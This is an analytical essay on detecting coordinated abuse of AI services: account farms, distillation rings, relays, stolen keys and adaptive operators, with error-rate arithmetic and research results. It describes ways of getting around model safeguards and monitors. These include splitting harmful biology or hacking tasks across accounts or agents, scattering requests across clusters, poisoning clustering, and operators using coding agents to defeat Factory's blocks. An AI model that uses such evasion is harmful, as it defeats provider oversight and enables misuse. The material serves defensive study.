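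Stytch's system examines the technical details of each new user's device and recommends that Kilo Code allow, block or challenge the sign-up. Challenged users must verify a credit card before getting the credits, while most others see no extra step. Stytch also groups accounts with similar device details so the team can review them together and shut down whole account farms.

Stytch says many attackers disappeared but doesn't say how many abusive accounts there were before and after, or how many honest users it challenged. Even if abuse fell sharply, the card check may explain most of the drop, because it raises the cost of each farmed account whether or not anyone groups the accounts. The team had also noticed the farms from bursts of sign-ups before it installed the system.

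### Who is behind a ring?

Linking accounts to each other is easier than linking them to the company behind them, especially when a relay service is involved. Clustering can identify the relay's accounts, but tracing some of their requests to an AI company requires other evidence. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It doesn't explain how it divided these accounts' exchanges among the three companies, so the totals for each company are less certain than the finding that the accounts were fraudulent.

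Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence, but it hasn't published the metadata. Metadata that matches named employees would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, and Johnson notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for that attribution.

Both companies compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it used the February cases to argue for restrictions on chip exports and sent the June letter before a Senate committee hearing on AI. These interests are a reason to want evidence that others can check, though they don't make the accusations false.

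Replies from the accused companies are scarce. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it hadn't answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The Reuters report on the September accusations, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, includes no reply from any of the companies. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reports no answer.

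Others have rejected the accusations. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that the claims against Alibaba reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called similar claims by US agencies groundless and said that AI developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The spokesperson was speaking on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, and so wasn't responding to the report's details.

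Whether distillation is normal has no bearing on the claim that operators used false identities and stolen cards to obtain access. A more direct objection is the lack of public evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers had raised this objection to US government claims about one of Moonshot's models. But the objection mainly concerns who was responsible. Anthropic could be right to ban 5,380 accounts for using false identities even if it were wrong about which company's requests they carried.

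### Error rates and comparisons with simpler rules

Anthropic's distillation disclosures give no precision or recall for linking accounts. Anthropic has reported a false positive rate only for its request classifiers. Stripe's figures for Radar don't include recall, and Stytch gives no error rates for Kilo Code. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, covers detecting campaigns under the heading "Measuring progress", so OpenAI treats campaign detection as something to measure.

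*Clio* comes closest to comparing its method with a simpler rule. It reports that several of the abusive operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but not how many accounts such a search would have found. The paper also compares Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning the conversations in each cluster were, and the average rating correlated fairly well with the share that the classifiers flagged (r = 0.71). But this tests whether the two methods agree about harmful content, not whether either can recognise accounts with a common operator.

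An AI provider could measure precision by checking random samples of the accounts it has linked, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap. If Anthropic checked 300 of the 24,000 accounts at random and confirmed that all were abusive, it could be 95% confident that its precision was at least 99%. The check would have to use evidence that wasn't used to group the accounts.

Recall is harder to measure, but reports from other companies could help. If a cloud provider independently identified 200 accounts in a ring, and Anthropic had already linked 150 of them, that would suggest a recall of about 75% for that ring. The estimate would only hold if the accounts the provider found weren't unusually easy or hard to detect.

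## What happens when the operators adapt?

Precision and recall measure how well a detector did against the operators of a particular period. Those operators notice when they lose accounts and can change how their other accounts behave. Grouping accounts and labelling the groups rely on four assumptions that operators may then break: accounts in a ring resemble each other, each account represents one actor, past labels describe future abuse, and nobody has planted accounts to mislead the algorithm.

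### The attack on Factory

The most detailed public account of operators adapting to an AI company's defences is Factory's *The Droid Wars* (2025). Factory makes a coding agent called Droid and gave each new organisation a free trial. Organisations could sign up without speaking to anyone, but had to pass a bot check and verify a phone number.

On the evening of 11 October 2025, a Factory employee noticed unusual patterns in the company's spending on model use. Many new organisations had joined and seemed to be using Droid normally, so this could have been ordinary growth. Factory then compared its log of model requests with its records of what people did in the product. More than 20,000 organisations created within three days were sending requests that otherwise looked legitimate but lacked signals that the genuine Droid client produces. Those signals were a side effect of how the client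 communicates with Factory's servers, and nobody had designed them to catch fraud.

The operators had built a network of proxy servers that could get model access interchangeably from Droid and at least two other coding agents. Their software created accounts, claimed trials, replaced blocked keys and moved traffic to another provider when Factory tightened its checks. Factory's staff got into some of the Telegram channels where sellers advertised the access. Many of the uses discussed there, such as role-play, were harmless in themselves, but some involved attacks on other companies. Factory's chief technology officer told Cybersecurity Dive that the operators wanted to build a large-scale fraud and cybercrime operation. Factory blames a large group based in China, but hasn't published the evidence.

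Once Factory began blocking accounts, the operators changed their methods within days. They made their requests look more like the genuine client's, changed IP addresses more often and disguised identifiers that Factory's systems compared. Factory infers from the speed of these changes that coding agents were reading the error messages and proposing fixes. Public code supports this, since some changes credited AI assistants and major features appeared within hours, although a team of several programmers could also explain the speed.

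Factory responded with its own agent, Droid. Two employees connected it to the live logs, and it wrote classifiers and a system that blocked accounts automatically, all running within hours. Factory reports that fraudulent use fell by about 95%, with "near-zero false positives", but it gives no count of the mistakes, and its support staff had to restore access for some legitimate users. The 95% figure comes from internal metrics, which can only include abuse that Factory recognised. If some operators had learned to imitate the client perfectly, their requests would have counted as legitimate use. Factory also has a commercial interest in reporting success, because it sells Droid.

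Factory left a few fraudulent accounts open to watch their operators, and saw some of the abusive traffic move to other providers as its checks became stricter. Factory doesn't say how much moved. If four-fifths of the traffic that left went to other providers, the 95% fall at Factory would be a net fall of only 19%.

### When accounts in a ring stop looking alike

Language models make it easy to give every account its own wording and habits. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detectors of coordinated propaganda. They added invented campaigns to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, and a language model wrote all their posts. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four promoting the campaign's message.

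The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Campaign that is easy to spot | Campaign that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Perfect when channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords it |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vaguely worded post a day |

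Comparing posts by meaning worked best, but even with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, the quieter campaigns were still hard to find. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. But a campaign that makes one post per channel instead of four needs four times as many channels to publish the same number of posts.

A ring on an AI service has no slogan to repeat, so the results may not transfer exactly. But cover requests would lower the combined similarity score described earlier, which compares the average of each account's prompts. Suppose two accounts send requests on one subject, so their prompt similarity is 1. Each then fills half of its traffic with its own unrelated subject. If the embeddings of the three subjects are equally long and at right angles to each other, the similarity falls to 0.5. If cover makes up 80% of the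 traffic, it falls to 0.06, but the operator can sell only a fifth of each account's allowance.

One reply is to look for links that a ring can't avoid making. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, study rings that sell services such as fake reviews. The accounts have to review the customers' products, even if they also review other products as camouflage. FRAUDAR gives a group S of accounts and products the score

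g(S) = (sum of 1 ÷ log(dⱼ + 5) over all reviews within the group) ÷ (number of accounts and products in the group)

where dⱼ is the number of reviews that product j has received from anyone. A review of a popular product counts for less, because many unrelated people review it. Camouflage reviews go to products outside the group, so they change neither the sum nor the group's size. If the weights depended on how many reviews an account had written, camouflage would work, because each extra review would reduce the weight of the fake ones.

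FRAUDAR looks for a high-scoring group by starting with all the accounts and products and repeatedly removing whichever one leaves the highest score. It then returns the best group it came across. Hooi and colleagues prove that no group in the data can score more than twice as high as this one, which limits how many fake reviews a ring can hide. In their TripAdvisor data, a ring of 50 accounts reviewing 100 products could hide less than 2% of the 5,000 possible reviews, or fewer than two per account, however much camouflage it added. The calculation assumes that at least half of each product's reviews are fake.

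The guarantee is weaker when honest users form a dense group, because the limit depends on the densest group FRAUDAR finds. A ring can then be equally dense without standing out. On a Twitter network of 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR returned a group of about 4,000 followers. Hooi and colleagues checked a random sample of the group by hand and judged 57% to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users outside it. The difference is good evidence that the group was unusual, but far too weak to justify banning everyone in it.

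An AI provider would also need an equivalent of the reviewed product, something that many of the ring's accounts must use and few other people do. This could be a narrow task that a distiller wants the model to do, but not a prompt template, since a language model can reword it endlessly. People who only farm free trials may have no common target.

Detecting quieter rings also means flagging more innocent users. To catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's meaning-based detector had to flag 17% of the real channels. It flagged about 30% of channels on alternative geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relayed the same news sources were especially likely to look coordinated. When the real channels were replaced with simulated ones written by a language model, background similarity was about 40 times higher and every detector failed.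 As more of their honest customers let agents write their prompts, AI services could have the same difficulty.

### When an account carries many people's requests

Sending cover requests uses up a ring's allowance, but a relay service gets the same disguise for free because it mixes together requests that its customers pay for.

The number of relays is uncertain. Markovic (2026) gives 80,000 in the headline, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but "over 10,800" in the summary. Either figure would count servers, not businesses, and one business can run many servers.

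Suppose a relay has 20,000 accounts that each send 100 requests a day. One customer is collecting training data and sends 20,000 similar requests a day, which the relay spreads evenly across the accounts. Each account sends one of these requests a day, which is 1% of its traffic, so no account looks like a distiller's. A provider that compared individual requests instead of accounts would see 20,000 similar ones and could then check which accounts sent them.

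To respond this way, the provider has to search two million requests a day instead of 20,000 accounts, which makes 10,000 times as many possible pairs. It also has to compare text from unrelated customers, including those who have done nothing suspicious, and it can't do this later for customers whose text it has agreed not to keep.

After finding a relay, the AI service still has to decide whom to act against. Banning the relay's accounts cuts off all of its customers, some of whom may not know where their answers come from, while the distiller can buy access from another relay. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Legal action could stop a reseller that would survive repeated bans, but it takes longer than the reseller needs to open new accounts.

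Shared accounts also make the labels less reliable. If investigators confirm an account as abusive because of one customer's requests, a model trained on the account's whole history also learns from the other customers' behaviour. The customer who broke the rules may be using a different account the next day.

### When past labels go out of date

If an operator changes methods every five days and a label takes 30 days to arrive, the label describes what the operator was doing six changes ago. Operators may change for other reasons too, as MiniMax did when it redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new model's release.

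*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier, which labels messages as spam or legitimate, and a spammer, who can change messages at a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost change that would get a message through, and makes it if the cost is less than the gain. In the test, this limit let the spammer add or replace up to 20 words in each message.

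Dalvi and colleagues also built a classifier that accounts for this. For each message that looks innocent, it finds the spam messages a spammer could have disguised to produce it and adds up their probabilities. The team tested both classifiers on 481 spam messages.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary classifier | Spam missed by the classifier that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
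| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary classifier missed every spam message once the spammer added words. The other classifier missed about as many as if the spammer had done nothing, and it flagged no legitimate messages in that test. However, it was given what each change cost the spammer and how much the spammer gained. An AI provider would have to guess both and also foresee what kinds of change an operator could make.

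When the two sides kept responding to each other, they never settled on a stable strategy. Spammers added certain innocent words, so the classifier learned to associate those words with spam. The spammers then stopped using them, the association disappeared from the new training data, and the words became useful to spammers again. A provider that trains only on its most recent bans could get into the same cycle. Keeping older examples would help, but the model would learn new patterns more slowly.

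A provider can also choose a rule that still works after people respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The solution is to account for the cost of faking when setting the requirement.

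Suppose a provider gives each new account a trustworthiness score and wants to offer a $10 trial only to accounts that deserve at least 4 points. If faking a point costs $5, an operator will fake up to two points, so the provider should require 6. But an honest user with 4.5 points now has to spend $7.50 to fake the missing 1.5 points or go without the trial.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of faking has a simple form, such as a price per point. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to rules that only have to be better than their close neighbours. Neither result rules out finding a rule that works reasonably well. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt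 and colleagues' method did better than a standard classifier when spammers gamed the system even a little, although the costs in their model were only rough guesses.

### When operators plant accounts

An operator can open accounts purely to disrupt the clustering. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), using single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups if a chain of close neighbours connects them. They placed artificial samples in the gaps between clusters, so the algorithm could keep the clusters apart only by dividing the data more finely.

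One test used 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, which formed three clusters. Adding ten images, about 1% of the data, split the worst-affected digit into about 34 clusters. Adding only two raised the total number of clusters to 100, the most the test allowed. In another test, with 475 malware samples, adding 25 more raised the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25. Randomly generated samples had almost no effect in either test, so the attack depended on knowing where to place the added samples.

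The attackers in these tests knew all the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, whereas an operator on an AI service sees only their own accounts and which of them have been shut down. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the algorithm or its settings, but an operator would still have to find out whether the attack had worked.

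Either kind of damage could help a ring. The pieces of a split cluster may each be too small to attract attention, and the provider may hesitate to ban anyone if the ring's cluster has merged with a university class. Biggio and colleagues also hid 100 images of the digit 3 inside the cluster of 6s by altering them moderately. Altering them more made the attack fail, because the images in between no longer connected the two groups.

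The provider can make such bridges harder to build by requiring an account to have several links, such as the ten in the earlier example, before it joins a cluster. A single planted account then can't connect two groups, but the rule also misses any ring of ten or fewer accounts, because each member can have at most nine links to the others. The provider can also form clusters from long-standing accounts and then assign new accounts to them. New accounts can't distort those clusters, but a new ring can't form its own cluster either, even though new rings are what the provider most wants to see.

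When an operator wins an appeal for an abusive account, the provider wrongly labels that account as legitimate. A provider that tests clusters for an excess of confirmed abuse should therefore not clear a whole cluster because of one successful appeal.

### When does a ring stop paying?

A provider doesn't have to win every round of this contest if it can make the ring unprofitable. Suppose an account brings in y dollars a day, costs c dollars to replace and lasts an average of T days before the provider bans it. Over its life it brings in yT. If the operator uses a share d of the account's capacity for unpaid cover requests, the income falls to (1 − d)yT. The ring loses money when

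(1 − d)yT < c

Each account in the invented ring makes 90 requests a day. If a request costs 2 cents at the official price and the operator resells it for a tenth of that, each account earns 18 cents a day. The table shows how quickly, on average, the provider has to ban accounts to make the ring lose money.

| Situation | Income per account | Replacement cost | Time limit for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
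| Ordinary resale | $0.18 a day | $1 | 5.6 days |
| Half of the requests are cover | $0.09 a day | $1 | 11 days |
| Each account needs a bought identity | $0.18 a day | $30 | 167 days |
| An agent uses up a $25 trial in an hour | $2.50 an hour | $1 | 24 minutes |

A few long-lived accounts can greatly raise the average account life. If the provider bans 95 of every 100 accounts after one day but the other five last 200 days, the average is 11 days, and the ordinary ring in the first row would still make money. The provider therefore gains more from finding the few long-lived accounts than from banning the others a few hours sooner.

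The income from abusing a free trial also stops when the allowance runs out. Providers can therefore cut the allowance instead of detecting abuse, but honest users then get a smaller trial. Fortune (2026) describes a possible alternative in which customers pay in digital currency for AI services as they use them, which would leave less unpaid use to steal.

Blocking accounts at sign-up reduces T to zero. Fortune reports that after a company using Stripe blocked fraudulent accounts, its conversion rate rose from one trial in 25 to one in three. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the company had blocked 22 of every 25 trials. At $25 per trial, the cost of gaining each paying customer would have fallen from $625 to $75.

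The inequality applies to operators who resell access. A distiller wants the answers themselves and may value them at more than the official price, so bans limit how much it collects but may not make the collection unprofitable.

The inequality also leaves out punishment, which could deter operators even when detection is rare. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show that checks deter faking when

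probability of detection × loss when caught ≥ advantage of faking over the best honest alternative

In the paper's example, an applicant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if caught faking. Faking a document reduces the payoff by 0.2 and earning a real qualification reduces it by 0.6, so faking has an advantage of 0.4. Being caught instead of accepted lowers the payoff by 2, so checks that catch at least 20% of fakes (0.4 / 2) are enough to deter faking.

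An AI provider has much less to threaten a ring with. A banned operator loses a cheap account and pays no fine, whereas an honest user may lose years of conversations or a tool they need for work. Harsher bans therefore mostly hurt people flagged by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for society.

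### How different is this from payment fraud?

Payment fraudsters adapt too. Dalvi and colleagues list fraud detection among the fields in which people learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. Several of the problems described here also occur in payments, though they are worse on AI services. Operators on both kinds of platform can use coding agents to change their methods quickly. Payments also have a version of the relay, in which a merchant puts other businesses' sales through its own account. Labels arrive late in both fields, although an AI provider has fewer chargebacks to learn from.

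Late detection, even when accurate, is less useful against AI abuse than against payment fraud. A bank that discovers fraud in time may be able to reverse the payment or freeze the money, but an AI provider can't take back an answer. If the provider bans a distiller after a month, the distiller still keeps a month's worth of training data.

Payment fraud also differs in kind because stolen money has to reach an account the fraudster can withdraw it from. Investigators can try to follow the money through each step, even if fraudsters add more. On an AI service, a relay can copy an answer and send it to anyone, and the provider sees only the relay's request. Disguise can therefore hide more, because no trail of transfers leads to the ring's real beneficiary.

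A farmed trial leaves no victim to report it, just as the bonus fraud in Bestpay's data left no cardholder with a charge to dispute, so this is not a fundamental difference between the two.

### Which replies are worth their cost?

The most durable features are those an operator can't change without losing income. The signals that exposed the accounts at Factory were easy to fake once the operators knew about them, but a long record of successful payments takes time and money to build. The number of answers a distiller needs is also hard to change, although the distiller can spread them over more accounts. When accounts are expensive, operators have a reason to reuse them, and Guo and colleagues point out that this reuse makes their method possible. Making accounts more expensive to replace can therefore improve detection as well as reduce profit. But honest newcomers have no payment history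 either, so a provider that relies on such features will be more suspicious of them than of established customers.

Identity checks make an account more expensive to replace, but how much that helps depends on what the account is worth. Kirk reports that Anthropic offers start-ups up to $100,000 in free credit and Google up to $350,000. An operator who resold $100,000 of credit at a tenth of the official price would take in $10,000, so a $30 identity would be a trivial expense. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, the routes that operators exploited most. Concentrating checks there makes sense because a ring has the most to gain from those accounts and fewer people have to show a document.

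Even there, an identity check proves only that someone had a valid document and passed the test, not that this person uses the account. Anthropic says on its help page that it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. That promise protects users, but it may also prevent the company from using the documents to link accounts.

A provider can also delay its bans or refuse to explain them, so that operators can't tell which behaviour gave them away. The invented ring makes 36,000 requests a day, worth $720, so waiting a week lets it take another $5,040 of model use. Factory kept this cost lower by blocking most accounts and watching only a few. A provider could also ban on a fixed schedule, which would separate each ban from the action that triggered it. This wouldn't suit free trials that an agent can exhaust in an hour.

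Keeping a classifier's details secret helps for a while. Hardt and colleagues warn that these details can leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the classifier's decisions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, show that an attacker can learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them without knowing how they work. A ring with thousands of accounts can learn from the decisions made about each one.

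An honest user gets only one decision and may need an explanation to contest it. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users who lose accounts by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. A provider that keeps its reasons secret should at least have a person who can see the evidence review the appeal. That person could correct the mistake without revealing how the detector works to the user, who may be an operator posing as an honest one.

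Sharing indicators between providers addresses the movement that Factory saw. Suppose a false identity costs $30 and the operator can earn $15 with it at each of three AI companies. The identity is worth buying because it brings in $45. If a ban at the first company leads the other two to refuse the identity, the operator earns at most $15 and loses money. If only one company refused it, the operator could still earn $30 at the other two, enough to cover the cost.

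But the indicators have to last long enough to be useful. The operators at Factory often abandoned an IP address after a handful of requests, so a list of addresses could be out of date before another company received it. An address may also belong to a household whose connection a proxy service used. Payment cards and identity documents last longer, but companies need stronger grounds to share them, and a mistake does more harm. If three companies act on the same false report, the person reported loses access to all three and has to find out which one made the error.

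## Can the method catch harmful work done in small amounts?

Clustering is best at catching abuse that requires many requests. At the prices in the earlier example, a reseller earns a fifth of a cent per request, so 300 requests would bring in 60 cents. A distiller needs far more than 300 answers. Both have to open many accounts and automate them, and the automation makes the accounts resemble each other. Someone planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon may need only a few hundred answers, and can type the requests by hand into two or three accounts.

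Anthropic's September 2026 report includes several small cases. A group in Russia that wrote software for armed drones had nine accounts, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. An Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build malware and phishing pages, and split the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. The relay customer who drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application needed about an hour, so a detector that processed new data every four hours, like the one at Liu's payment platform, might not have run until the job was finished.

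### Keeping a record of each user's requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies how a provider could notice a harmful project that one user has split into innocent-looking questions. It measures how much using a well-protected model helps someone whose own model is unrestricted but weak, and how easily the provider can detect that use. The paper first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

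The main test uses 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models get wrong and protected models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into parts, asked GPT-5 about those parts and combined the replies, it got 45% to 51% right, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The parts are hard to recognise individually. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of only 0.60 on them. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

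Brown and colleagues therefore judge users instead of prompts. Their defence gives every prompt a suspicion score and keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. If it kept only the most recent prompts, a user could push the harmful ones out by asking plenty of innocent questions. When a new prompt arrives, a language model classifies the user as harmful or harmless based on all the saved prompts together. If the user is classified as harmful, the provider refuses their later requests.

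In tests on histories of 10 to 400 prompts, this raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B. The larger model was apparently better at detecting how the saved prompts were related.

The defence is still too inaccurate to block people automatically. In one test, 1% of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% of the flagged users were harmful. The paper lists a "false positive rate" of 87%, which is the share of flagged users who were innocent, not the share of innocent users who were flagged.

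Brown and colleagues count it as a success that precision stayed between 13% and 19% however much the harmful users diluted their prompts. But precision was 17% even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. If the histories in that test also had at most 400 prompts, at least nine in ten harmful users would have had no harmful prompts. A detector could then catch 90% of harmful users only by flagging almost everyone, so the 17% may just be the share of harmful users in the test.

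The defence also requires the provider to trace all of a person's prompts to one stable account. Someone who sends 30 harmful prompts through 30 accounts leaves only one in each account's record, so the language model never receives them together.

### What does it cost to switch accounts?

Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that switching accounts takes effort, because the attacker has to keep setting up accounts and finding new ways to pay or pass verification. Providers could also add identity checks like those at banks. Moving between accounts may also create unusual patterns that the provider can detect.

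Anyone who needs only a few accounts can buy them cheaply. At $30 each, the lowest price in the AWS listing mentioned earlier, ten accounts would cost $300. Anthropic describes a criminal who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. Using a separate account for each of 300 requests would cost $9,000, or 0.6% of the lower figure. That price per request would ruin a reseller but would hardly matter to an extortionist, though it might discourage someone who is merely curious.

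Bans don't always cause a long delay either. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

The argument that a provider may notice the switching is stronger. Ten accounts bought from several merchants over a month produce no burst of sign-ups, but each merchant may have thousands of other accounts that share its proxies or devices. This is how Anthropic linked the account behind the orthopoxvirus application to a banned account farm. Clustering can therefore expose a small customer through a large merchant, even when the customer's behaviour is unremarkable. The provider still has to work out which of the merchant's customers is dangerous.

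### When the account is the wrong unit

An attacker can also steal access to someone else's account instead of buying one. Anthropic reports that this happened in a set of attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it.

The affiliates appeared unrelated and used their own tools and ways of working. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Another specialised in breaking into software suppliers to reach their customers' data. Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation, which ran from collecting login details to extortion.

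The combined similarity score might not have grouped these affiliates, because it compares timetables, prompts and choice of model. To connect them, a provider has to ask what each account's work is for and where it fits in a longer plan. This evidence is easy to over-interpret, since many unconnected criminals steal passwords and then demand money. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it grouped or how it ruled out coincidence. A mistaken grouping would have done little harm to innocent users here, though, because each affiliate's activity justified a ban by itself.

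During several of the intrusions, the attackers stole their victims' AI keys. They used one customer's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to keep developing a website that sold stolen card details. During that time, the customer's account contained both the company's legitimate work and the attackers' criminal work.

A detector that averages an account's behaviour could easily miss a thief who uses a company's stolen key for a small share of its requests. Suppose the company sends 9,900 requests a day and the thief sends 100. If the embeddings of their requests are equally long and at right angles, the account's new average has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with its old one. The provider would have a better chance of catching the thief if it compared each session with the key's history, because the thief's sessions might look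 nothing like the company's. It could then cancel the key without banning the company.

Anthropic also describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software rotated among the keys, which spread the work over several accounts and mixed it with the owners' requests. Most of the activity in each account could have been the owner's. The provider would have needed to group the hacker's sessions without merging the accounts, because merging them would have joined unrelated customers and judging each one separately would have split up the hacker's work.

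### The smallest ring that labels can reveal

The excess test described earlier flags a cluster if it contains more confirmed abusive accounts than chance would explain. Small rings rarely contain enough. If investigators confirm a share q of all abusive accounts, a ring of n accounts contains nq confirmed ones on average. In the invented example, q was 3%, so the ring of 400 had 12 confirmed accounts.

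The table uses that same 3% and the same service, with 50 confirmed accounts among 100,000. It assumes that the provider divides all accounts into clusters of the size shown and applies the Bonferroni correction, and that the ring fills exactly one cluster.

| Accounts in the ring | Confirmed accounts expected | Confirmed accounts needed | Chance that the test flags the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 4 | 99.8% |
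| 100 | 3 | 3 | 58% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 3 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.3% |

Under these assumptions, the test has an even chance of flagging a ring of about 90 accounts and an 80% chance of flagging one of about 140. The test usually needs three confirmed accounts, so the smallest ring it can detect has roughly 3/q accounts, where q is the share of abusive accounts that investigators confirm. Raising q would help, but investigators would have to confirm 30% of all abusive accounts for a ring of ten to contain three confirmed accounts on average.

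Real clusters are messier, so the true minimum is probably higher. The rules that keep innocent people out of clusters, such as the ten-link minimum, also exclude small rings.

A group of three accounts is also not unusual. It could belong to a family, three colleagues or one person with separate accounts for different jobs.

The provider therefore needs evidence that is convincing without a large group of accounts, such as a request that clearly belongs to an attack, a report from a victim or a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it.

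Investigators can start with one confirmed account and search for others with the same card, device or proxy. This is much easier than searching the whole service for suspicious groups of three. If each of the 50 confirmed accounts had two close neighbours, investigators would have only 100 more accounts to check. But with 3% of abusive accounts confirmed, 91% of three-account rings would have no confirmed member.

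Investigators should check every account in a small group instead of taking a sample. In the drone case, checking five of the nine accounts at random would have left a 44% chance of missing the one that did the weapons work. If they had missed it, the group would have looked harmless, because the other eight accounts were ordinary.

### Linking related requests across accounts

A provider could replace scarce labels with weaker evidence that is available for every request. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does this with a monitor that runs as requests arrive. Unlike the 2025 benchmark, which has the same first author, the paper does not assume a stable account.

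1. A language model gives each request, together with its conversation, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor turns the conversation into an embedding and finds the clusters whose centres are closest. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
4. When a single request looks suspicious enough, or several moderately suspicious ones accumulate in a cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

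Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The last step is slow but rarely runs, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the monitor on tasks from hacking exercises. An AI system had split the tasks among agents that didn't know the overall aim, and the researchers hid the agents' conversations among harmless ones.

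| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

Linking conversations clearly helped, and it caught attacks about 30% earlier. According to the paper, the advantage shrinks but persists as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the monitors had different false positive rates at the two traffic levels.

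A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. With a million harmless conversations a day and a false positive rate of 1.5%, the monitor would refuse something in about 15,000 of them. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the results don't show that the monitor could identify all the accounts involved.

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that different wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version compares each request with several clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. An attacker who makes few requests leaves less related activity for it to use, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve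 the problem.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for ones that serve the same hidden goal, even if they are about different subjects. This suits small projects better than grouping by topic, but the paper warns that the search would have gaps if the requests were spread over several accounts or providers.

Even a provider that reads every request correctly can't always tell whether several accounts belong to the same person. The three accounts in the ransomware example at the start could belong to one criminal or to three strangers, and the requests, timing and account details could be the same in both cases.

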